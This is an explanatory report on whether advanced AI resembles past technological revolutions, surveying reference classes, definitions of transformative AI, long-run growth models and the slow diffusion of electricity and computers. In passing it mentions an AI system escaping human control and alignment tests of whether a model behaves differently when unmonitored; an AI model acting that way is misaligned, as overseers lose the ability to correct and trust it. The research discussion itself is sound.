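# Is Advanced AI Like Past Technological Revolutions, and What Would That Mean for Priorities?

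## What advanced AI is compared with, and why the choice matters

Advanced AI means AI systems that come close to, match or exceed skilled people across most valuable cognitive work. No society has lived through the arrival of such systems, so people mostly judge how much they matter, and what to do about them, by comparing them with something that has already happened. They compare AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the atomic bomb, or the arrival of something like a second intelligent species. A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to make a prediction about a new one. Much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from people using different reference classes.

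The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand production to machines and factories in Britain between roughly 1760 and 1840. It began largely in the cotton industry of a few northern counties, where cloth merchants invested in machinery to secure a steady supply of goods. Britain also built steam engines and canals and produced much more iron in these decades, and by about 1840 the change had reached continental Europe and the United States. Historians later grouped these events under one name, though people at the time had little reason to connect them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) explain in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that historians give the period so much attention because, unlike in earlier bursts of prosperity, growth became self-sustaining and has continued to the present.

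Steam power was also a general purpose technology, the economists' term for one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the other standard examples. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast these with the light bulb, which is not a general purpose technology. Output per hour grew faster while light bulbs were spreading, but once everyone had them the extra growth stopped, though the gain in output remained. A general purpose technology adds to growth for longer because people keep inventing new goods, processes and ways of running a business around it. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI already meets all three conditions. Brynjolfsson (2022) sees a good case for calling AI the most general of all, since solving the puzzle of intelligence would help solve many other problems.

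### Four families of comparison

Electricity and computers are the most familiar precedents. The exact phrase "AI is the new electricity" returned about 37,000 Google hits when Ding and Dafoe were writing *Engines of Power* (2021). They wanted military analysts to take the phrase seriously. They thought too many analysts treated AI as a narrow advance like the aircraft carrier, whereas electricity had changed warfare slowly, through many separate military innovations and through more productive industry. Perez (2024) ties AI more closely to the computer, as part of a larger revolution that began with microprocessors, continued with the internet and is still in the middle of its diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use by firms, governments and households.

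The second family consists of the two great breaks in economic history, the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, in which hunter-gatherers took up farming and settled down. People who compare AI with these have in mind a change in how the whole system behaves. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, calls the Industrial Revolution a "phase transition", after which the old parameters no longer hold.

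According to the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons often do so because they see no closer precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. They can make this comparison without thinking the two technologies are alike in other ways. It is also useful to know when a policy that worked for warheads would plainly fail for software. Researchers can use more than one precedent. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses nuclear technology to examine risk, the Industrial Revolution to examine work and productivity, and fifty years of computing to examine continuity.

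The fourth family of comparisons likens advanced AI to the arrival of a new kind of agent, with goals of its own and perhaps more ability than the people it meets. Dynamos, steam engines and warheads, by contrast, have no aims, and people decide what to do with them. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the danger is that machines supplant humanity, and the remedy is to make sure AI "remains a human tool". Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, makes a less exotic comparison with corporations, armies and political parties. Societies have always struggled to control these, using a patchwork of methods that sometimes fails disastrously, and an AI system that escapes control would be a new case of the same problem. So even people who think AI is unlike any earlier machine have some history to draw on, though it is political rather than technological.

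### General purpose or revolutionary

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes comparisons with electricity from comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, which people often treat as supporting the same conclusion. He argues that AI is now beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, as electricity and the digital computer did. Those precedents suggest that AI will transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered way, because many frictions delay an invention's effects.

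Garfinkel's other claim is that if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, it would also be what he calls a revolutionary technology, and a period of unusually profound change would probably follow. He finds no good parallel for such a period in electricity or computing, and considers the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions the closest analogues.

These claims need different evidence. Anyone can check the first by looking at how widely firms use AI and what they invent with it. The second depends on whether AI will do most of the work that people now do, which a count of today's uses cannot settle. Someone could therefore accept the first and doubt the second. Someone who accepts both could still wonder whether AI would spread as slowly as electricity did. Some of that delay came from people having to reorganise their work around the new machines, and a system that replaced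 the people might need less reorganisation.

Writers use "revolutionary" in different senses. Perez also calls AI "almost certainly revolutionary", but means that it will create new platforms and industries and transform or eliminate old ones. Electricity easily meets that definition. In Garfinkel's terms, this is closer to calling AI a general purpose technology.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify the precedents by how many parts of life a technology changes (breadth) and how large those changes are (extremity). At every level, they require the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war but left most of the economy unchanged, so they count as narrowly transformative. Electricity changed nearly everything, but it did not by itself change the long-run trends in human welfare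 as the Industrial Revolution did. They reserve the term "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Electricity is a technology, but the Industrial Revolution was a cluster of technologies bound up with social change, and historians do not agree that steam or any other single invention caused it. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution therefore raises the question of why one invention should do what none has done before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI is arguably a method that yields a cluster of technologies, among them language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. That seems a fair reply to this objection, but it gives no positive reason to think that the cluster will be as powerful as that of the Industrial Revolution.

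### What "transformative AI" means

The most influential attempt to make the larger claim precise came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. In 2016 it explained that its AI grants were meant to help secure good outcomes from "transformative AI", which it defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Our World in Data points out that this term describes AI's effect on the world, whereas "human-level AI" describes what a system can do. A system could therefore count as transformative without resembling a human mind, and a very humanlike system would not count if it changed little.

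Other writers use different thresholds for transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions, the loosest of which, from Michael Horowitz, includes any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Their own scheme adds to the confusion because it uses "transformative AI" for the electricity level and "radically transformative AI" for what Open Philanthropy calls transformative AI. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in Open Philanthropy's sense.

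Open Philanthropy found that most newcomers misread the definition, and it thought the mistake understandable. Business and political leaders had been talking for years about a similar-sounding idea, a "fourth industrial revolution" in which AI would follow steam, electricity and computing. But people who use that phrase usually mean something far smaller. To show the difference, Open Philanthropy published a chart of six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. All six are nearly flat for millennia and then rise sharply after the first Industrial Revolution. The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions are minor by comparison. Readers who expected AI to be the fourth in that series were therefore expecting a change that would barely be visible on the chart.

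The data come from Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which began as an Open Philanthropy investigation and ended as a personal project. The six measures are:

- life expectancy at birth
- economic output per person
- the share of people living in extreme poverty
- the energy each person captures per day, in food, fuel and materials
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technological power in general
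- the share of people living in a democracy

Life expectancy changed far more after industrialization than before it. The pre-industrial world average may have drifted by about five years, somewhere between 25 and 30. Plagues must have pushed it down sharply for a while, but as far as Muehlhauser could tell, it always recovered to roughly its earlier level. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

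The chart is quite reliable on the size of the jump, which is far larger than any plausible error in the early figures. It is less reliable on the details. Muehlhauser drew the ancient stretches of some lines as gentle slopes because data were lacking, and the estimates for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of West and East. No long-run series exists for happiness or for the quality of social life. Muehlhauser also left out inequality, partly because nobody has long-run figures for inequality within countries and cities, so the chart shows how much the average person gained but not who was harmed along the way. Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the rise, but calls that assumption "quite plausibly wrong".

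Open Philanthropy used the chart to explain how large a claim it was making, and said it was not defending the claim there, so the chart is not evidence about AI. In 2016, it forecast at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036.

### From a comparison to a list of priorities

People who accept one of these comparisons usually also accept several predictions, including how large AI's economic effects will be and how soon they will arrive. People who think of electricity expect growth of a familiar kind, while people who think of the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions may expect explosive growth, meaning economic growth about ten or more times faster than today's. An article published by the IMF (2025) says that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, and argues from those same cases that AI's full economic effect will take time.

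The comparison people choose also comes with a view about who will gain and who will lose from AI. In the early decades of British industrialisation, output per worker rose much faster than real wages. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, and some people expect AI to repeat it. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the period is not a template for a technology that badly harms workers' living standards. The comparison also comes with a view about control, and on this people who think of AI as a new agent disagree with nearly everyone else.

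The last prediction, and the easiest to overlook, is about leverage, the degree to which action now can change the long-run outcome in a direction that people can foresee. Leverage depends a good deal on lock-in, which happens when a state of affairs lasts for a very long time and is hard to reverse. The QWERTY keyboard, which dates back to an 1878 patent, is a harmless example. A more serious one comes from Open Philanthropy, which suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed, though most of them had yet to arrive. If AI is like this, the time to influence it is before most of its effects are visible.

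People use predictions like these to decide what should be done, but a comparison with past technologies supports a priority only when combined with an explanation of why the past turned out as it did. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) argues that two centuries of great inventions brought no widespread job losses or social collapse, that AI is another such invention, and that the case for stringent global regulation therefore fails. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* also compares AI with earlier technological revolutions, but favours regulation, provided that the rules target AI's effects rather than broad fears about the technology itself. The two differ on why the earlier revolutions turned out tolerably well, and Brookings considers government responses a crucial part of the reason.

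People probably sometimes choose a comparison because it suits a policy they already favor. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, does not think any one metaphor is strictly right or wrong. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he warns that the choice of metaphor could determine the shape of AI policy. It is therefore sensible to test each of a comparison's predictions separately. Dafoe does this with speed. He classes AI as a general purpose technology but still expects its political and economic effects to come faster than those of most earlier ones.

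The priorities fall into two broad kinds. One is technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Some researchers train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Others study a model's internal computations to work out what it is doing and why, or test whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

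Structural and political work deals with institutions, law, the distribution of income and power, and relations between states. It includes designing taxes that spread the gains from automation, writing laws that require developers to report accidents, and negotiating limits between rival powers. Much of it aims to reduce structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and institutions rather than from any one person's malice or error. Dafoe's example is a race in which each developer cuts corners on safety because the others might.

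The choice of comparison affects how much priority goes to political work and how much to technical alignment research. If AI is like electricity, people will stay in charge of it, and the open questions are who benefits and who governs. If it is more like a new agent, fair institutions will not help much unless somebody first knows how to make the systems do as they are asked. In practice, the two kinds of work overlap. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, which is political work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Governments can agree to that, but they will need technical alignment research to achieve it.

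## How much growth the Industrial Revolution precedent supports

The boldest prediction people draw from the Industrial Revolution is that economic growth will speed up again. Growth of 20% or 30% a year would be far faster than anything the richest economies have experienced, and most people do not believe such forecasts. A common reply is that someone in the 1700s would have found the coming growth just as hard to believe, and would have been wrong.

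Halperin (2026), in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, shows how the same history can support opposite expectations about future growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived in that time without changing the trend. Over the past million years, though, the time it takes world output to double has fallen from roughly 100,000 years to a few decades. Halperin thinks people's expectations depend on which of these records they start from.

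### Growth in jumps and growth that keeps accelerating

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled estimates of world output going back two million years as a series of periods, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his model, a faster-growing kind of economy starts small inside a slower one and eventually outgrows it. In the version he preferred, three modes fit the data well.

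| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson suggested that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why no economy grew that fast earlier. He thought the next jump might come within a century. If it is about as large as the previous ones, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" something of this kind.

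The precedent supports this estimate only weakly. The estimate rests on three earlier jumps, one of them from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The world has also never grown at the industrial rate in the table. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the difference by supposing that the shift to industry was still under way. He also fitted a simpler curve that adds the modes together. It matched the data nearly as well, but it gives a range of about 18 days to four years for the next doubling time.

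Roodman used a model with no jumps in it. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman starts from the idea that a larger economy grows faster:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes only about 68% as long. An infinite number of doublings then fit into a little over three times the length of the first. The formula therefore gives infinite output at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. Roodman's full model, which also includes depreciation and random shocks, puts the median date at 2047.

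The reasoning behind the formula is that a bigger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Economists can easily explain accelerating growth this way, but they find it harder to explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since the nineteenth century, and usually have to assume that steadiness.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. Three researchers fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960 and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman takes an infinity as a sign that the formula omits something that will eventually matter. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it has looked over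 the past two centuries. An AI boom and a disaster are both consistent with that conclusion.

The model also fits the most relevant centuries badly. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1960 has been slower. It fits income per person much worse than total output. When Roodman fitted it to income per person, more than half of the simulated histories had reached infinity by 6600 BC. For most of history, total output grew mainly because population did, so a good fit to total output is weak evidence about how fast living standards can rise.

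### Weak data and a one-off change

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel examines the data behind these curves to test Michael Kremer's claim, from an influential 1993 paper, that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy ever since people began to farm. Garfinkel finds that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better archaeological data Garfinkel examines are, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim.

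He also proposed a rival explanation, which he considers at least as consistent with the evidence. Growth may have been slow and roughly steady for a very long time, then sped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Gregory Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a similar pattern in England, where growth in economic efficiency rose from nearly zero to nearly 1% a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, no long-standing trend points to another, and anyone who predicts one has to explain what will cause it.

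One commenter, replying to Garfinkel under the essay, accepts that the early figures are mostly noise. A 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could be enough to erase the apparent acceleration over the following 1,500 years. But the commenter argues that discarding these figures leaves the question open, because they also supplied some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration. The better data after 1500 show growth accelerating over several centuries, which a model with a few periods of constant growth fits poorly. Such a model also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better than it does. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots world output against doubling time and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, though its researchers call their analysis very crude.

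The data for the ancient world are too poor to settle this. Garfinkel's argument weakens the idea that a growth explosion is already due, but it does not count against a new cause of growth. He thinks AI might be one if it ultimately replaces human labour.

### From a fifteenfold rise to a forecast

A simpler argument needs only British figures, which Clancy (2026) gives in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* Income per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then accelerated over roughly two centuries, and averaged about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. Income would double in about 990 years at the earlier rate and in 68 years at the later one.

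That is roughly a fifteenfold rise in the growth rate. If today's 2% rose by the same multiple, income would grow about 29% a year and double in less than three years. British incomes did not quite double in the 63 years from 1850 to 1913, whereas 29% annual growth would multiply them by about nine million over the same length of time.

The multiple is also very sensitive to the starting figure, because 0.07% is so close to zero. Halperin puts growth at 0.01% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1% after 1870, a hundredfold rise. With that multiple, the same calculation would predict growth of 200% a year. A forecast for the 2030s should not depend so heavily on a small disagreement about growth in medieval England.

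Clancy's own objection is that growth at ten times the average would have seemed more normal to people at the time than it would today. Average growth was tiny before the Industrial Revolution, but income varied a good deal from year to year, so years with about 0.7% growth, ten times the average, were fairly common. Today, ten times the average would be around 20%, and years like that are much rarer.

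For illustration, suppose the standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how much yearly figures vary around their average, was four percentage points in the old economy and is two points now. Growth of 0.7% or more would have occurred in more than two years out of five in the old economy. Growth of 20% would be nine standard deviations above today's average, so nobody would ever expect to see it.

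Clancy therefore measures the Industrial Revolution in standard deviations rather than multiples. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the rise in average growth, which was 0.95 percentage points, and divide it by the standard deviation of yearly growth in that period.
2. Multiply the answer by the standard deviation of yearly growth today.
3. Add the result to today's average growth.

For frontier economies, the ones with the most advanced technology, this gives about 2.8% a year. That would be a real improvement, but only about a tenth of what multiplication gives. The two answers differ so much because average growth in the old economy was tiny compared with its yearly swings.

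Multiplying assumes that growth rates change in proportion, so that a rise from 2% to 29% is equivalent to Britain's rise from 0.07% to 1.02%. Adding the change is just as natural. If AI added the same 0.95 percentage points that Britain gained, growth would be about 3%, close to Clancy's figure. There is some evidence for thinking in amounts rather than percentages. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across many countries and periods, total factor productivity, the part of output that more machines or labour cannot explain, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) had found that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but increases of that size would still leave growth far below 29%.

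Clancy's method also makes an odd assumption, that the size of an economy's ordinary ups and downs shows how large a lasting change in growth can be. Bad harvests and recessions have little to do with whether machines can replace workers. If governments became better at preventing recessions, the method would predict a smaller effect from AI, for no good reason. One good year is also much less surprising than sixty in a row. Clancy gives a strong answer to people who say that 29% growth would be no stranger today than 1% was in 1700. But to know whether AI could produce such growth, we have to look at what holds growth back.

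### What held growth back, and what does now

Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main limit on growth. People could have more children and build more ploughs, but they could not make more fields, and each extra worker on the same field added less food. *Explosive growth from substitution* uses a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson to argue that Britain's growth accelerated when it escaped this limit. From about 1750, population, wages and the stock of capital all grew quickly. In the old economy, that would have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply, but rents stayed almost flat. Land must have become less important, and the obvious reason is that coal and steam power were replacing energy from fields and forests. This shift could have produced the whole acceleration, even if nothing else had become more productive.

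Labour plays a similar role today. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021, published when the grantmaker was called Open Philanthropy), higher output supported a larger population for most of the past 10,000 years, and the extra people raised output again. This feedback loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when rising output stopped producing more workers. If AI systems and robots could do people's work, firms could use higher output to build more of them, and the loop would start again.

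So far there is little sign of it in the economic statistics. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. To know how close an AI takeoff is, economists would need to find out how much labour goes into AI, including chip design, data centre construction and power generation. *Explosive growth from substitution* calls for this research and reports no serious attempt at it. The mechanism also distinguishes the two great historical precedents. Farming made people far more productive but left them as dependent on land as before.

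AI could also speed up growth by producing ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes this as a flywheel. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the automated research produces more ideas. In the paper's model, each new idea is harder to find than the last, which slows the flywheel but doesn't stop it.

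The larger brake in their model comes from what they call weak links. Most production needs many different tasks, and doing one of them brilliantly does not make up for doing another badly. Economists measure how well tasks can stand in for one another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They then ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, the gain is:

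new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, and infinite productivity in software would raise output by less than 1%. All cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer might be a third of GDP, and infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth. Spread over ten years, that larger gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

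These results depend heavily on σ. Automating cognitive work raises output by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes. If displaced office workers moved into nursing or construction, more of the work that AI cannot do would get done, and output would rise further.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even with existing machines still improving. This supports their view that growth depends on removing one weak link after another. The underlying measurement is less reliable, because they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, much of the productivity advantage of machines over people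 disappears from their results.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at those tasks.

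Others expect the weak links to be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that annual growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Under the default settings of the model in Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% at some point between 50% and 70% automation. Work by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) compares with that of Jones and Tonetti, allows for a singularity even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

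So economists on both sides can build a model in which growth explodes. They mostly disagree about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks and how much the tasks it cannot do will hold back the economy, neither of which can be inferred from medieval growth rates.

### Forecasts for the next fifteen years

Some of the people building AI expect explosive economic growth soon. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed that advice. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean a doubling every year, or 100% annual growth.

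The economists Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive economic growth once machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

As part of their argument, they recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and working out the annual growth rate from that. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%. They suspect that most people who did this would choose a much lower growth rate.

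Moll and Imas also argue that double-digit growth would require several conditions to hold at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, not only in software, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. There would have to be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to not destroy much of the value. AI would also have to automate research well enough for technological progress to accelerate sharply.

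Even a very large improvement in one industry can add little to GDP, because people shift their spending elsewhere. If AI makes legal advice almost free, they will spend more on housing, on care from other people, and on whatever else remains scarce. Those things then make up a larger part of the economy, and their slow improvement holds down total growth.

Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, since growth of 12% would contradict what they say about the coming decade. They stress that their baseline is very uncertain and call it an illustration rather than a forecast. The baseline is still well above Clancy's 2.8% and at least double the current rate of about 2%.

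Economists at Anthropic's own research institute hold a view closer to Moll and Imas's than Amodei's remark would suggest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Growth reaches 15% only in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economists do not say that the extreme path is likely, but they think it is worth working out.

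The Industrial Revolution seems to make a large acceleration somewhat easier to believe, but it doesn't make 29% growth the default estimate. Growth of 3% to 5% requires much weaker assumptions. Anyone who expects 30% has to believe that AI will soon do nearly all kinds of work, including physical work, and has to support that with evidence about AI.

### What growth can say about priorities

A growth rate is most useful for judging how much time societies will have to adapt. At 29% annual growth, an economy expands as much in one year as it would in nearly 13 years at 2%. Parliaments would have to rewrite tax law and rebuild welfare systems in a fraction of the usual time, so it would make sense to do more of that work in advance. Fast growth would also give governments more to share out, if they had the power and will to collect it.

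Growth is a much weaker guide to who receives the money. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows by 15% a year while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Many people could be worse off despite that growth. Whether they are depends on whether AI makes their work more valuable or replaces it, and the models with the fastest growth are generally those in which AI replaces nearly everyone. A person who expects explosive growth therefore has more reason to worry about distribution, even though there would be far more to distribute.

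Slow growth is not a sign of safety either. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. AI has to become good at almost every task to speed up the whole economy, but it may need to be good at only one to do great harm. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Someone who expects growth of 3% can therefore still think that technical alignment is urgent.

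## How quickly general purpose technologies change an economy

How much an invention eventually adds to growth and how soon it does so are separate questions. People usually cite steam, electricity and computers as evidence that the effect takes a long time to arrive. Crafts finds that all three had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity.

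James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Crafts estimated that steam contributed almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, more than 80 years after the patent. Water power was often cheaper for much of that time, and steam became dominant only after engineers built engines that burned far less coal.

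### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power stations in 1882. Electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations.

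The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. One large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine, so every machine stopped when the engine did. Long shafts wasted power, so builders packed the machines close together on several floors and put those that needed the most power near the engine.

At first, many factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but according to a discussion published by O'Reilly, it gave them little advantage over steam. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

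To get there, several groups of people had to do different things, and many of them had to wait for one another:

1. Engineers had to develop cheap, reliable small motors, and power companies had to supply cheap current over wide areas.
2. Owners had to build new factories. An old one that still worked was often worth keeping, so growing industries, which were building anyway, moved first.
3. Architects, electricians and managers had to learn how to design and run the new plants.
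4. Firms had to reorganise jobs around the new layout and retrain workers to do them.

Economists call the first of these "complementary inventions" because the original invention is worth much less without them. Computers needed them too. A firm that put its paper forms on a screen gained little until it redesigned the work the forms were for. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity growth eventually sped up, averaging 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but fell to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016.

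That second slowdown came just as AI was starting to improve quickly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, consider four explanations. AI might be a disappointment, or statisticians might be missing its benefits. A few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting resources fighting over them, since two of the most profitable early uses of AI were placing online ads and automated trading. Or firms might not yet have reorganised enough to benefit from AI. They favour the last explanation, partly because it is consistent with both optimism about the technology and the weak productivity statistics.

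Reorganising can temporarily lower measured productivity. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the new design as output. If the redesign works, productivity later rises by more than the new machines alone would raise it.

People could use this argument to excuse any technology that has not yet delivered its expected benefits. Electrification is remembered partly because it did deliver them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list some technologies that did not, including nuclear power "too cheap to meter" and flying cars. The benefits can also be short-lived. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, thinks electrification is a good precedent but wants people to give equal weight to two other cases. One is the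 computer boom, which faded after about ten years. The other is the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radical new technology.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and because they expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

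*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages of AI progress that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, followed by the slower work of adapting firms, professions and laws. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. In a World Bank presentation of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, then people who use the editor to make simple apps. A high score on a test of the model doesn't show that the editor works well.

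Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in real use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. Self-driving cars are another example. Developers had to make rare failures even rarer, and they could only learn about those failures as fast as they could safely put cars on the road.

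Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when researchers published its failure rate in 2021. Although the case gives hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly, it is rather poor evidence that they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, which would let governments learn as they go. They therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning defences spread across society that limit harm and help people recover from it. They oppose drastic measures designed for a superintelligence that nobody can control. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, its main harms, such as inequality, will resemble those of earlier technologies, and drastic measures would make things much worse.

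In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view now that AI is much more capable. They now call advanced AI "transformative", expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI changes the economy. Calling AI "transformative" is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2025 essay already described electricity as both transformative and normal. Unlike Open Philanthropy, they do not use the word to mean a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

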